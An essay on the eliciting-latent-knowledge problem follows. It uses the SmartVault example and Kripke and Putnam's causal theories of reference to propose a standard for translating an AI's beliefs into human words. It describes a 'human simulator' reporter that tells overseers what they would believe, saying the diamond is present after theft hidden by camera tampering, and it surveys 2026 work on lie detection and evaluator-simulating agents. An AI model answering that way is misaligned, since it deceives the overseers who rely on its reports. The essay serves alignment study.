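# Causal theories of reference as a standard for translating an AI's beliefs into human words

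## The problem of translating an AI's beliefs into human words

An AI system can model the world in terms quite different from the ones people use. To learn what such a system believes, people need to translate its internal variables into human words. They also need a standard for judging whether the translation is correct, one that determines which part of the system's model, if any, matches a word such as "diamond". One candidate comes from the philosophy of language. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word refers to whatever kind of thing is the causal source of its use. On that view, "diamond" matches whatever represents that source in the AI's model.

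In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, the need for such a standard arises in the problem called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. "Latent" means hidden from the people who ask the questions. For example, a model's internal state may carry information about events that no camera shows. In the thin sense of "belief" used here, an AI believes that the diamond is gone if its internal state represents the diamond as gone and its predictions depend on that.

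### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. An AI operates the vault's actuators because they work together in ways too complicated for the owner to manage. The AI's core is the *predictor*, a learned model that takes a camera feed and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor, a second model trained on human judgments rates the forecast videos, and the vault executes a sequence whose video rates well.

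This protects the diamond only if the diamond is safe whenever the video looks good. The search may also find a sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a fake, or one that lets a thief put a screen in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look just as good. The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think that is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat those too, and they consider it unstable to keep adding sensors to defend against one's own AI.

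If the camera will show a diamond because of a screen, something in the predictor's computation has to track the screen for the forecast to be right. So the proposal adds a second output to the predictor, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Humans label simple cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and anyone watching can tell what happened. The developers train the reporter on those labels and hope it will still answer correctly when nobody can follow events.

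### Two reporters that agree in training

To test that hope, Christiano and colleagues assume a predictor simple enough to analyse, one that does inference on a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from each variable to the ones that depend on it. It specifies the probability of each value of a node given the values of the nodes pointing into it. The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and for the action sequence, computes the joint probability distribution over all the others, and reads off the second part of the video. They concede that no real network is this tidy, but a training method meant to work whatever the predictor's internal structure should also work in this easy case.

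The humans who write the labels have a Bayes net too, in their heads, with different nodes. Two reporters now fit the same labels.

The *direct translator* maps the predictor's variables onto human concepts and answers questions using those concepts. Suppose the human has a node for where the diamond is, with the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has one node for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position. The translation is then a short function that searches the positions for the diamond and checks which of the human's options its position falls under. If the diamond is very far away, the answer is "out of the country".

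The *human simulator* takes only the action sequence and the two parts of the video from the predictor. It feeds these into a copy of the human's net and answers with what a human would believe after seeing the same evidence. In the simple cases humans believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and training on those answers does not favour the direct translator (and any mistakes in the labels favour the simulator). The two reporters give different answers when tampering is good enough to fool a person. The human simulator then answers "yes" when asked whether a stolen diamond is still there, and the search goes back to favouring plans that fool people.

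### The vault model

Five variables are enough to reproduce the difficulty. Each takes the value 1 for yes or 0 for no.

- *D*: the diamond is on the pedestal.
- *T*: someone has tampered with the camera so that it always shows a diamond.
- *V*: the video shows a diamond.
- *B*: the human believes that the diamond is on the pedestal.
- *L*: the human labels the case "yes".

The arrows run D → V ← T and V → B → L. In the simplest version V is 1 if either D or T is 1, B copies V, and L copies B. Call this the vault model. D and T can combine in four ways:

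| D | T | V | B | L | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |

D and B differ only when the diamond is gone but the video still shows it. This can happen even when the human reasons well. Suppose she starts out 90% confident that the diamond is in place and thinks tampering has a one-in-a-thousand chance, independent of theft. Once she sees a diamond on the video, her probability that it is there should be 0.9 / (1 − 0.1 × 0.999), or about 0.9999. The predictor has processed an action sequence that she can't follow, and it assigns a probability of 0.99 to tampering and 0.02 to the diamond still being there. It predicts the same video with about 99% confidence. When asked about the diamond, the direct translator reports 0.02 and the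 human simulator reports 0.9999.

A predictor good enough to forecast what people will say about the video may well contain both D and B. B is a *human-belief variable* because it represents what humans believe, while D represents what is true. D and B match the label equally well in the three cases where they agree.

### When the variables do not line up

The vault model simplifies translation in one respect, because D is a single node already labeled "diamond". The example of the (x, y, z) positions also simplifies it, though less obviously. The translator has to work out where the diamond is, but the predictor's list of things that can occupy a position already includes diamonds. A predictor that tracked only atoms, or fields, or something humans have no name for, would have no such entry.

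An *ontology* is the set of objects, properties and variables that a person or an AI uses to model the world. An *ontology mismatch* occurs when an AI's variables do not correspond one to one with human concepts. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the textbook example, humans model the world as rigid bodies and the AI models it as atoms. Christiano and colleagues doubt that mismatches are likely to take this form. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which a network's internal computations do not correspond to anything a human would recognise as an abstraction.

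Christiano and colleagues consider whether people could adopt the predictor's net as their own, since it makes such good forecasts, and use it to label the hard cases. But the net that forecasts best may have dropped the nodes for "diamond" and "robber", and then people couldn't use it to label anything except the video itself. They would be like people who receive the source code of a simulation they live in. Someone might eventually find the true correspondence between parts of the code and everyday objects, and it might then seem obvious. But Christiano and colleagues want a description of how people would recognise a correct correspondence for any net they might face.

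Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in a wiki that covered AI alignment, poses an earlier version of the difficulty, in which the AI has a goal to pursue instead of questions to answer. A programmer who knows atomic physics but no nuclear physics tells an agent to make as much diamond as possible. The agent's model represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it, so the programmer can write the goal as a count of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. Then the agent learns from experiments that atoms have parts. The commonsense response is to identify carbon atoms with nuclei of six protons and carry the goal over, a step Arbital calls *utility rebinding* but gives no formula for. If the agent could consider only atomic hypotheses, its simplest remaining explanation would be that a giant computer, built of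 classical atoms, simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls what the agent's webcam shows. It would then try to maximise diamond in the universe outside that computer. Even an agent that rebinds sensibly has to decide whether to count carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons.

### What would make a translation correct

Two functions of the variables in a predictor that tracks atoms could each be proposed as the translation of "diamond". The first returns "yes" if the thing on the pedestal is a lattice of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. The second returns "yes" if the thing is hard, clear and brilliant. They agree on every ordinary diamond and every empty pedestal, but they can disagree about a good fake. If we call the first function the correct translation, we are claiming that "diamond" picks out a kind of stuff and that the stuff's appearance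 is only a clue to it. This is a claim about the word's *referent*, the thing or kind of thing in the world that it picks out. Inspecting the predictor more closely won't settle that claim, because it depends on how people use the word.

Christiano and colleagues list signs that a model "knew" a better answer than it gave. The question must be unambiguously about something in the world, which they call Z. Z must have observable effects that the human roughly understands. Some feature of the AI's computation must correlate robustly with Z, and that correlation must be part of why the AI performs well. Most of these conditions are causal, and they would help find the part of a network that tracks Z once someone has said what Z is. But Christiano and colleagues rely on judgment to decide what makes a question about Z. They acknowledge this, and don't expect a formal definition of the problem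 until someone has solved it.

In the meantime they restrict themselves to *narrow* elicitation, which covers only questions that already mean something to the human, in situations where anyone who understood what had happened would agree on the answer. Every method they examined fails on some clear cases, so they think the unclear ones can wait. They also argue that clear cases may be enough for safety, because once it is debatable whether the humans are alive and well, something has already gone wrong.

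In one borderline case, an AI explains flu by viruses while its overseers explain it by miasma, or bad air. Suppose ten people fall ill with flu after a party. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, since something real produces the pattern that people use the word to explain. If a terrorist had poisoned the ten guests instead, they would like the AI to say that miasma was absent, even though the overseers would see the same pattern. Both answers apply the word to whatever actually causes the illnesses it is usually used to explain, even though the theory of bad air is wrong. This is roughly what a causal theory of reference recommends. Christiano and colleagues take a similar approach to a strawberry assembled atom by atom. Whether it is "really" a strawberry may have no clear answer, so it is better to ask whether it came from a strawberry plant. One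 can then ask the same about the plant and its seed, until the chain reaches a plant that grew before the AI did anything strange.

Setting such cases aside postpones only part of the question about reference, because the rest arises even in clear cases. When a diamond has been stolen and replaced with a fake, the human simulator gives the wrong answer. Calling that answer wrong assumes that "diamond" is about what is on the pedestal, not the viewer's state of mind. Nobody disputes this assumption, but a standard has to reach the same verdict for a predictor whose variables have no names, where nobody can simply point to D.

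### Where the work stands in 2026

ELK remains an open problem. ARC ran a prize competition soon after the report, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. It has since turned to a more basic project, finding mechanistic explanations of why trained networks behave as they do. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who came back in 2026 as executive director, gives that project about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes the researchers redundant. Experiments on current language models are also discouraging. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that try to elicit true answers from a model with no labels, or with labels only for easier tasks. No method did reliably well, and performance dropped when, for instance, a prompt mentioned a character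 who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. They ran that test on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, so the size of the effect may be different in larger models. At the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and tested four lie detectors on them. The detectors that relied on internal activations or output probabilities did much worse than they had on models merely prompted to lie. A judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 0.82 balanced accuracy, partly because the researchers had used that same reasoning to verify the beliefs. Other groups, including Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, are still building the test models that such experiments need.

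The question of reference arises directly in some of the newest proposals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on data that separates "someone claimed x" from "x". In the vault model, this amounts to keeping L apart from D from the start. They give requirements for this sorting step but no finished algorithm. They also note that the wider pattern of evidence has to fix a sentence's meaning, because writing the sentence as a fact does not. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) deals with systems that put a network's internal activations into words. It assumes that the wording is true of the activation, and calls this the ELK problem "sidestepped rather than solved".

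*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact statement of the problem so far, and it makes a similar assumption. It counts an answer y to a question about a variable Y as honest if no other value of Y is more probable given the AI's own model and what the AI has observed. If a predictor gives the diamond a 2% chance of being on the pedestal, its honest answer to whether the diamond is there is "no". Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty. Even if the evaluator never errs in training, a method that selects agents only by their training performance may produce one that simulates the evaluator, and this agent will answer dishonestly wherever the evaluator would be wrong. The definition of honesty requires Y to be a variable in the AI's model, so they assume that the model has the same variables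 as the real environment and that every question unambiguously names one of them. They leave ontology mismatch and reference to future work.

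## How causal theories say words get their referents

Friedl and colleagues could assume that every question names one variable in the AI's model. Philosophers of language have argued for more than a century about how a word comes to name anything. Until about 1970, most accepted some version of the *description theory*, on which a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. Kripke and Putnam argued instead that what a word refers to depends on the history of its use. They applied this idea to people's names and to words for substances, such as "gold", "water" and "diamond", though neither discussed "diamond" much.

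### The description theory

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell gave the description theory of names its classic form. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, so something other than acquaintance has to connect his name to him. A description such as "the man who taught Alexander the Great" seems to do this, in which case the name refers to whoever taught Alexander. John Searle and Peter Strawson later allowed a cluster of descriptions, so a speaker could be wrong about a few of them and still refer to the right man.

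Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, the text of three lectures he gave at Princeton in January 1970, broke the cluster version into six theses. For a name X and a speaker A, they are roughly these:

1. There is a cluster of properties that A believes X to have.
2. A believes that some of these properties, alone or together, pick out exactly one individual.
3. If exactly one object has most of the properties (some may count for more than others), that object is the referent of X.
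4. If no single object does, X has no referent.
5. A knows, without having to investigate, that X has most of the properties if X exists.
6. It is a necessary truth that X has most of them if X exists.

Kripke accepts the first as a definition and rejects the rest. He adds that in any such theory, the properties used to explain a name's reference must not depend on that reference. For example, someone who decides to use "Glunk" for the man he calls "Glunk" has not picked out anyone.

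### Feynman and Gödel

Kripke uses the name "Richard Feynman" as a counterexample to the claim that a speaker must have an identifying description in mind to refer to someone. An ordinary person who is asked who Feynman is may answer that he's a physicist or something. He would say the same about Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist, and he doesn't suppose that the answer fits only one person. Yet he is still talking about Feynman when he uses the name. A defender of descriptions could deny this, but would then have to accept that if the man asked "What did Feynman do?", he would be asking about no one.

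Other speakers seem to have an identifying description but can't explain it without using the name. They know Einstein as the discoverer of relativity, but when asked what relativity is, they say it's Einstein's theory. Kripke counts this as a clear case of the circularity that his extra condition forbids.

The Gödel case attacks the claim that whoever fits the description is the referent. Its steps are:

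1. A speaker's only identifying belief about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic.
2. In fact a man named Schmidt did the work, and his friend Gödel somehow got hold of the manuscript and received the credit.
3. If a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's description, this speaker's "Gödel" refers to Schmidt.
4. It does not. The speaker has a false belief about Gödel, not a true belief about Schmidt.
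5. So a name does not always refer to whoever fits the speaker's description.

The story is invented, and the third step only applies the description theory to it, so the argument depends on the fourth step, a judgement about what people would say. Kripke supports that judgement with real cases. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for the natural numbers. Richard Dedekind discovered them first, and Peano credited him in a footnote that readers then ignored. Nobody concludes that these people have been talking about Dedekind all along. Similarly, if "Columbus" referred to whoever first realised that the earth is round, people who believe that about Columbus would be using his name to refer to some ancient Greek.

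Kripke thinks the name in "Gödel uses a diagonal argument at this step" refers to Gödel even if Schmidt wrote the proof, because the speaker would withdraw the remark on learning of the fraud. He grants that the speaker may be interested in whoever wrote the proof, which is why one might say the remark is about Schmidt.

A name can also refer to someone even if the description people associate with it fits nobody. Kripke reports that biblical scholars think Jonah was a real prophet but that nearly everything in the Bible about him is legend. If they are right, "Jonah" refers to someone who did none of the things people know him for.

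A more careful description theorist might switch to "the man to whom people attribute the proof". That works for one speaker only if others have some independent way of referring to Gödel. If everyone relied on this description, it would be circular and wouldn't pick anyone out. Strawson had suggested that one speaker could borrow a reference from another, for example by using "Gödel" to mean the man Jones calls "Gödel". Kripke objected that speakers forget or misremember their sources. Suppose someone learned "Cicero" from people who were discussing the Roman orator, but now thinks he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. Strawson's proposal implies that he means the spy, but Kripke holds that he means the orator, because the reference depends on where he actually got the name, whatever he believes about its source.

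### Rigid designation

Kripke's argument against the sixth thesis relies instead on the idea that names are *rigid designators* and most descriptions are not. A rigid designator is a term that picks out the same thing in every possible situation that we use it to describe. Aristotle might have died at age two and never taught anyone, but he would still have been Aristotle. In that situation, "the teacher of Alexander" would have picked out someone else or no one.

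A description theorist can concede this and keep the other theses by saying that the description fixes the name's referent but isn't a synonym for the name. Someone can use the length of a certain stick to fix what "metre" refers to, and the stick could still have been longer than a metre. So the argument against the view that names get their referents from descriptions rests mainly on cases like those of Feynman and Gödel.

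Kripke holds that words for kinds are rigid too, and this matters more for the vault than the status of names does. If all the mountains that contain gold had contained iron pyrites instead, then according to Kripke we should say that they held something other than gold, even if people there had called it "gold". The SmartVault's predictor also works with hypothetical situations, one for each sequence of actions. When the owner asks whether a diamond would be on the pedestal after a given sequence, "diamond" keeps the referent it has now, so a fake would not count even if everyone then called it a diamond.

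### Kripke's picture and his caution about it

In Kripke's alternative picture, parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends. Other people meet him, and the name spreads from one speaker to the next. Someone at the far end of such a chain, who heard about Feynman in the marketplace, can refer to Feynman without remembering who mentioned him or knowing anything that distinguishes him from Gell-Mann.

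A name enters the language in a *baptism*, in which someone points at the thing or fixes the referent by a description. Kripke's example of the second is Neptune, which the astronomer Le Verrier may have named, before anyone had seen it, as the planet that caused certain irregularities in the orbits of other planets. The name then passes from person to person along a *chain of communication*, and each person must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If I hear "Napoleon" and give the name to my pet aardvark, my use of it is causally linked to the emperor but refers to the aardvark.

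Kripke said he was offering a better picture than the description theory's, not a rival theory. He gave no necessary and sufficient conditions for reference and doubted that anyone would find them. He also raised some difficulties himself. A causal chain may run from children's use of "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but the children are probably not talking about the saint. In another example, a teacher borrows his neighbour's name and tells the class that "George Smith" squared the circle. It isn't clear that the pupils now believe something about the neighbour.

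Kripke also points out that the account does not reduce reference to causes, because the chain depends on speakers intending to keep the same *reference*, a notion the account does not explain. This matters to anyone hoping to compute referents, since even a complete causal graph of everything that led to someone's use of a word would not settle which links carried the right intention.

### Gold, tigers and the same kind of thing

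For words that name kinds, such as "gold", Kripke imagines a similar baptism, which he admits is artificial. Someone points to some items and declares that gold is the substance that all, or almost all, of them are made of. The word then applies to anything made of the same substance. Because of the "almost all", the original items can include a few lumps of fool's gold, and later users can conclude that those lumps were never gold.

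On this account, the features people use to recognise gold are only clues. If we discovered that an atmospheric illusion around the mines had made a blue metal look yellow, newspapers would report that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. Conversely, Kripke asks us to imagine animals that match a dictionary's description of tigers but turn out to be reptiles inside. We would say they were not tigers. He thinks people would have been right to say so even before anyone had studied the internal structure of tigers, because they already used the word for a species and supposed that its members shared something. When zoologists found out what that was, they did not change the word's meaning.

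Putnam had reached similar views independently. In *Is Semantics Possible?*, Putnam (1970) describes a *natural kind* as a class whose usual distinguishing marks are "held together" or even explained by deep-lying mechanisms. His examples are gold, lemon, tiger and acid. Gold's yellow colour, weight and resistance to tarnish go together because of what its atoms are like.

In *The Meaning of 'Meaning'* (1975), Putnam made the link between a sample and its kind explicit. When someone points at a glass and says "this is water", they assume that the glass holds the same liquid as most of what the community calls "water", a link known as the *same-kind relation*. Establishing whether two samples stand in this relation may take any amount of scientific work, but people can use the word without being able to recognise the relation. If the glass turns out to hold gin, the speaker's assumption is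 false, but "water" still refers to the same liquid as before.

People who know a word for a kind of thing have in mind what Putnam called a *stereotype*. Lecture notes from the University of Washington quote his description of it as "a conventional idea of what an X looks like or acts like or is". The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes, and someone who had never heard that tigers have stripes would hardly count as knowing the word. Stereotypes help people learn words and talk to one another, but they don't determine what the words apply to, since an albino tiger is still a tiger.

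### Elms, beeches and experts

Putnam made the same point as the Feynman case with elms and beeches. He said that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech, that of a big deciduous tree. Yet his word "elm" applied to all and only the elms, and his word "beech" to the beeches. The concept that a speaker associates with a word therefore does not determine what the word applies to, as the philosopher Louis deRosset summarises the argument in teaching notes.

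Putnam's explanation is that other people can tell the trees apart. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and reference*, calls this the *division of linguistic labour*. He hypothesises that every community has some words whose criteria only a few members know, and that everyone else's use of those words depends on structured cooperation with those few. A New Statesman (2025) article on Putnam's ideas gives the example of a diner who can't tell a porcini from a chanterelle but can still order either by name.

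Kripke's chain links today's speakers to the people who introduced a word, while Putnam's cooperation holds between people living now. The two can give a word different referents if today's experts sort samples differently from the people who introduced it. Normally they work together, because an expert who identifies a new sample as elm gives "elm" another grounding, which less expert speakers around her inherit.

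### Twin Earth

In the elm case, what fixes the referent could still be in an expert's head. Putnam's best-known thought experiment removes the expert. He imagines Twin Earth, a planet almost identical to Earth, with a counterpart for each person. Its lakes and oceans contain a liquid other than H2O, with a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody could tell it from water. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" means the same on both planets, and would correct themselves after analysing the liquid.

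Now put the story in 1700, when no one on either planet could do the analysis. Oscar lives on Earth and Twin Oscar is his counterpart. The argument runs:

1. Oscar and Twin Oscar are in the same psychological state.
2. Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ.
3. Twin Oscar's word "water" refers to XYZ and not to H2O.
4. So a speaker's psychological state does not fix what his words refer to.
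5. A word's meaning does fix what it refers to.
6. So a speaker's psychological state does not fix what his words mean.

The first premise has a flaw. Human bodies are mostly water, so if XYZ replaces water, Twin Oscar can't be a physical duplicate of Oscar. An example using diamonds avoids this, because people contain none, and Twin Earth could have H2O in its rivers but a different crystal in its jewellery. A deeper problem is what counts as a psychological state. Tyler Burge, who later extended the argument to words such as "arthritis", held that the twins don't think the same thoughts, since Oscar's are about water and Twin Oscar's are about something else. Putnam came to agree. If so, the premise holds only for psychological states in a narrow sense, those that involve nothing outside the person's body. Putnam had already made this distinction, after observing that in a loose sense even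 being a thousand miles from Paris is a state a person can be in.

The second and third premises rest on intuition. The University of Washington notes call the intuition that XYZ is not water crucial to the argument, and mention the alternative that XYZ is another form of water. Searle preferred a view close to this alternative. He argued that once chemists find that our water is H2O, we can choose to tie the word to the formula or keep applying it to anything with water's ordinary properties. If we tie it to the formula, he said, we would have to wonder whether Twin Earth has ice cream. The philosopher John Dupré objected that scientists do not in practice classify things, especially living things, by a single hidden essence.

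Kripke's reply would be that people already treat fool's gold in the way the second premise requires. That helps, though pyrites is a weaker test than XYZ, because an assayer could always tell it from gold with some effort. The premise looks safest for words whose users have long cared about the difference between the genuine article and a perfect imitation. Jewellers and their customers cared about it in the case of diamonds long before anyone knew what diamonds consist of. For "water" the intuition is less secure, since most people want it for drinking and washing, and XYZ would do for both. (Experimenters have since put cases of this type to ordinary speakers, who do not all answer as Kripke and Putnam did.)

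The fourth line follows from the premises, but a description theorist can accept it and adjust. Suppose both twins think of water as "the stuff in the lakes around here". Their psychological states match, but the descriptions pick out different liquids because "here" is a different place for each twin. Twin Earth therefore refutes the view that purely qualitative descriptions fix reference, but not the view that descriptions mentioning the speaker's surroundings do. Robert Nozick made a more general point to Kripke. If anyone states the conditions for reference without using the notion of reference, "the thing that meets those conditions" will be a description that the referent fits. Kripke accepted this but answered that such a description would be nothing like the ones Frege and Russell had in mind, and that ordinary speakers would not know it.

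The fifth premise is optional, because someone could hold that meanings are in the head while referents vary with the environment. As deRosset notes, Putnam reaches his stronger conclusion only by keeping the assumption that meaning determines what a word applies to. The fourth line is enough for translating an AI's beliefs, since it concerns referents and implies that a perfect model of a human's head would not by itself show what her words are about.

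Most philosophers have since come to accept *semantic externalism*, the view that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman that "We're all externalists now", though Searle and some others are exceptions.

### The theory as a schema

Neither Kripke nor Putnam wrote out a formula, and Kripke expected any formula to fail. To test the theory on a model such as the vault, though, one needs something more definite than a picture. The following schema combines their accounts of kind words:

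> A word W, as a speaker S uses it, refers to a kind K if and only if (a) K is the underlying nature shared by the samples in W's groundings, and (b) S's use of W descends from those groundings through a chain of communication.

A *grounding* is an event in which people apply the word to a sample that they are in causal contact with. The schema has many groundings instead of the one baptism in Kripke's story, because nobody named gold in a ceremony. Kripke notes that different peoples may have discovered gold separately, and that the sample grows as they find more. "Shared" has to mean shared by almost all the samples, because a few may be pyrites. A new item falls under W if it has the nature K, whatever it looks like and whether or not anyone can tell.

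Several important expressions in the schema are undefined, including "causal contact". When a jeweller looks at a stone and says "diamond", the causes of her utterance include the stone, the light it reflects, the image on her retina, her belief that it is a diamond, and the dealer who told her so. In the schema, the stone is assumed to be the sample, but nothing picks it out from the other causes. The choice is even harder when people name something by its effects, because any effect has a long chain of causes. For example, people identified electricity as the cause of certain experimental results, and heat as whatever produces a particular sensation.

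"Underlying nature" has the same problem. A stone on a jeweller's tray is a diamond, a crystal, a piece of carbon and a gem, and it has something in common with its neighbours as each of these. Putnam says that things are of the same kind when they agree in *important* physical properties, and that importance depends on people's interests. Kripke admits that where "same kind" is vague, the word is vague too. Ice shares the molecular nature of river water, but someone who asks for a glass of water would be surprised to get a glass of ice. If the samples have no common nature, Kripke says we may sometimes conclude that there are two kinds of gold, or we may drop the word, but he gives no rule for deciding which.

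Clause (b) does not specify which causal chains determine a word's referent. Napoleon the aardvark, George Smith and Santa Claus all involve a causal link of the wrong sort. In Gareth Evans's example, an honest mistake shifted the name "Madagascar" from part of the African mainland to the island. Kripke's requirement that the hearer intend to keep the reference rules out the aardvark case but not the Madagascar case, because Marco Polo had that intention.

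### "Water" before chemistry

Despite those gaps, the schema clearly implies that "water" referred to H2O in 1700, although no one at the time could have said so and learned people still commonly thought water was an element. People had always applied the word to rivers, wells and rain, and nearly all of those samples were H2O with small amounts of other substances dissolved in it.

Suppose that a visitor who knows modern chemistry meets a London brewer of that year. She hands him a flask and asks whether there is water in it. He can tell that it holds XYZ, but she has tasted it, boiled it and brewed with it, and it has passed every test for water available to her. Under the schema, the correct answer is "no", because as she uses the word, "water" has always referred to the stuff in the Thames. If he instead reported what she would conclude from her evidence, he would say "yes", like the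 human simulator. She lacks only the chemistry, so an extra camera would not help her, and no one has tampered with anything.

The visitor can answer her without first teaching her the chemistry, as long as he knows what the people she learned the word from had been applying it to. He doesn't need to share her theory of water either. If he translated "water" as "the element that fills rivers and quenches thirst", and insisted that it had to be an element, he would have to tell her that there was no water in the flask, in the Thames or anywhere else. On the causal account, she has a false belief about water, as the Gödel speaker has a false belief about Gödel, but her question is still about water and he can still answer it.

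This assumes that the word already had a definite referent in 1700. On Searle's view, nothing in the brewer's usage tied "water" to a molecular formula, and speakers could choose whether to do so once chemists reported their results. If that is right, the visitor would do better to tell the brewer that the liquid behaves like water in every way she has tested but differs in composition from what is in the river, and let her decide what to call it. Kripke holds that there was no such decision to make, because the use of the word had always allowed for finding out what the stuff really was. A reporter trained to answer only "yes" or "no" has to side with either Searle or Kripke.

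## The causal standard applied to an AI's world model

The visitor could answer the brewer because he knew what the people who taught her the word had applied it to. Judging an AI's answers in the same way means finding that source among the AI's own variables. According to the *causal standard*, a human word matches the variable in the AI's model that stands for the actual causal source of the word's use. The schema for kind words suggests a procedure for finding that variable:

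1. Collect groundings of the word. For "diamond", these are events in which someone in causal contact with a stone called it a diamond. A wish for a diamond isn't a grounding.
2. For each grounding, find the variables in the AI's model that caused the person to use the word.
3. Keep the variables that describe the sample, and look for a nature that nearly all the samples share and that explains the properties people recognise them by.
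4. Extend the word by the same-kind relation. Anything that the model represents as having that nature counts, whatever it looks like.
5. Compute the probability that the thing in question has that nature, given everything the AI has observed, and report it.

This requires the model to represent a lot about the world. A model that only predicts what one camera will show may represent nothing about jewellers or mines, and so nothing about how people came to use the word. Christiano and colleagues list signs that a model "knew" a better answer. One is that the AI understands everything relevant about how the human uses language, well enough to predict what people would say about the concept even in hypothetical cases. An AI that met this condition would have much of the material for the first two steps, though not necessarily in a form that anyone could read.

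### Running the procedure on the vault

In a grounding from the simple cases, the diamond is in place and nobody has touched the camera, so D = 1 and T = 0. The human sees a diamond on the video and labels the case "yes". To find what caused the label, we can change one variable at a time in the predictor's model and check whether L changes. Setting D to 0 makes V, B and L all 0, and setting V or B to 0 also makes L 0. Setting T to 1 doesn't change L, because the video already shows a diamond. The causes of the label are therefore D, V and B.

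V describes the video, B describes the human, and only D describes what is on the pedestal. The human was talking about what is on the pedestal, so the procedure keeps D. This depends on knowing what the human was talking about. A procedure that only looked for the best explanation of the labels could easily return B instead.

When the owner asks about the earlier plan, in which tampering is almost certain, the procedure reads off the probability that D = 1. It reports 2%, like the direct translator, rather than the human simulator's 99.99%.

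The one-at-a-time test works only on clean groundings. If D and T are both 1, changing either one alone leaves the label at "yes", so the test finds no cause further back than the video. Subtler definitions of causation can handle such cases, or the developers could leave these cases out of the collection.

In the vault model, D already stands for what we want, so there is nothing to do in the search for a shared nature. A predictor that tracks atoms gives it real work. Suppose the groundings include cut stones in rings, rough stones from a mine and the dark grit on a drill bit. The predictor represents their colours, shapes and locations, and these vary from one sample to the next. In nearly every sample, though, it also represents a lattice of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others, and this lattice explains why the samples scratch almost anything. The procedure then returns a function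 of many variables, which equals 1 if a lattice of that kind is on the pedestal. (Whether such a function behaves like a single variable when something intervenes on the atoms is a matter for the formal methods of matching causal models.)

### Actual history and the AI's version of it

Every step after identifying the groundings uses the AI's model, which may be wrong about the past, so the standard can be read in two ways. On the *world reading*, the word's actual history fixes its referent. On the *model reading*, the referent depends on that history as the AI represents it.

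The two readings agree as long as the AI is right about most of the groundings. A few mistakes don't change this, because the schema requires only that almost all the samples share a nature. The readings differ only if the AI is systematically wrong.

Suppose the developers collect all their groundings from one jeweller, who has called 500 stones diamonds while customers watched. All 500 were diamonds. But the AI has read a false accusation that the jeweller sold moissanite, a hard, clear crystal of silicon and carbon that most people can't tell from diamond by eye, and it believes the accusation. A thief then swaps the diamond in the vault for moissanite, and the AI correctly works out that he has done so. Its only false belief is about the jeweller. On the model reading, "diamond" matches the AI's variable for moissanite, so the right answer to "Is there a diamond on the pedestal?" is "yes".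 On the world reading, the word matches the AI's variable for diamond, so the right answer is "no".

Groundings from many mines, museums and workshops would have prevented this, because the accusation would then have affected only a small share of the samples.

The causal standard is defined in terms of the *actual* source of a word's use, so it commits us to the world reading. This seems right, because a false rumour about a jeweller doesn't change what the owner is asking. But an AI can run the procedure only on its own model. A reporter could therefore follow the model reading as a method, and we would use the world reading to judge whether the method had worked.

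An AI that accepted the world reading would treat its own view of the history as evidence about what the word refers to. Suppose it gives the accusation a 90% chance of being true, and gives the pedestal a 97% chance of holding moissanite and a 2% chance of holding a diamond. Its probability that the owner's question deserves a "yes" is then 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.875. Reporting that number would mislead her badly. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* recommends that an AI with several candidate matches for a goal concept ask its programmers which one they meant, especially if the candidates call for different plans, rather than optimise for a weighted mixture. A reporter could similarly tell the owner that the pedestal almost certainly holds a crystal of silicon and carbon, and ask whether that is what she calls a diamond.

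The world reading has another advantage if the AI takes actions as well as answering questions. If what "diamond" refers to depended on the AI's later beliefs, or on what people later said, the AI could change what counted as a diamond by changing either one. Arbital's research agenda therefore includes showing that an agent would treat the boundaries of its goal categories as a historical fact that its future decisions can't change.

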